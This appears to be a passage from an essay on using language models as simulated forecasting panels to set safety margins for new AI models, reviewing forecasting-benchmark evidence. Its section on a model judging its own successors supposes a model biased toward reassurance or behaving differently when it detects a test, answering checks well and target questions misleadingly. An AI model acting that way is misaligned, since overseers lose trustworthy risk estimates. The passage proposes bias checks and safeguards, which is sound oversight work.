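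That was slightly earlier than expected. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the institute had extended the trend in a straight line and projected parity for around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems have improved since. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions answered so far are mostly short-range and tend to come from databases.

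*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post by a pseudonymous writer, examines the market questions, where forecasters receive the current market price. By 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than that price, and none had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. A version of Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity on those questions may mean little more than that both stayed near a good price, and a panel on AI uplift has no such price to start from.

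People have done better than language models in direct contests, although the published results are older. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports four quarterly tournaments between bots and professional forecasters, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals led in all four, by 8.9 to 20.0 points, and the interval around their lead included a tie in only one. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites 2025 work by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 prediction-market questions.

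The best AI systems can now probably forecast short-range, well-defined events as well as strong human forecasters, or nearly so. This supports using them for questions such as what benchmark scores will be over the next six months, but it is much weaker support for using them to estimate how many criminals a more capable model would attract.

### A model that judges its own successors

If a developer puts its current model on the panel, that model helps set the margin for the next one. The developer's training choices could make the current model's answers more reassuring, whether or not anyone intended this. The two models may also share blind spots. If the current model's estimates leave out a way of using AI in an attack, tests designed with its help may omit it too. And a model that behaves differently when it detects a test might answer the seed questions well and the target questions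 misleadingly. None of the simulated-panel studies tested for this.

The best reply to doubts about using a language model is that its forecasts can be scored far more thoroughly than a person's, since no human panel would answer 200 questions every few months. Suppose a model's 95th percentile estimates are too low, so that outcomes exceed them 10% of the time instead of 5%. With ten independent seed questions, we would have a 35% chance of seeing no misses, and the fault could easily go unnoticed. With 200, we would expect about 20 misses, twice as many as well-calibrated estimates would produce, which would be hard to overlook.

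Language models answer quickly, but the developer still has to wait for new events to test them. Past events make poor seed questions because the model may already have learned what happened, and *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites evidence from Lopez-Lira and colleagues that telling a model to forget the answers doesn't make it respond as if it had never known them. Many questions about AI progress would also depend on the same few model releases.

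Scoring deals well with a model that forecasts badly, but poorly with one that is biased only about its successors. Such a model would resemble the artificial experts that were wrong only about economics, except that there would be no seed questions on the subject where it fails. A developer can partly check for this bias by asking the model the same question many times, changing only the name of the company or adding that a high estimate would delay the release. This wouldn't work with the developer's employees. If the estimates fall when the question names the model's own developer, the panel shouldn't use them. A biased model could still pass if it recognised the check, so the developer should also use models from its competitors and count each company's models as one expert.

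One rule would limit the remaining damage. Between meetings of the human panel, a simulated panel could widen the margin at once, but only the human panel could narrow it. A simulated panel biased towards reassurance could fail to widen the margin when it should, but it couldn't narrow the margin the human panel had already set.
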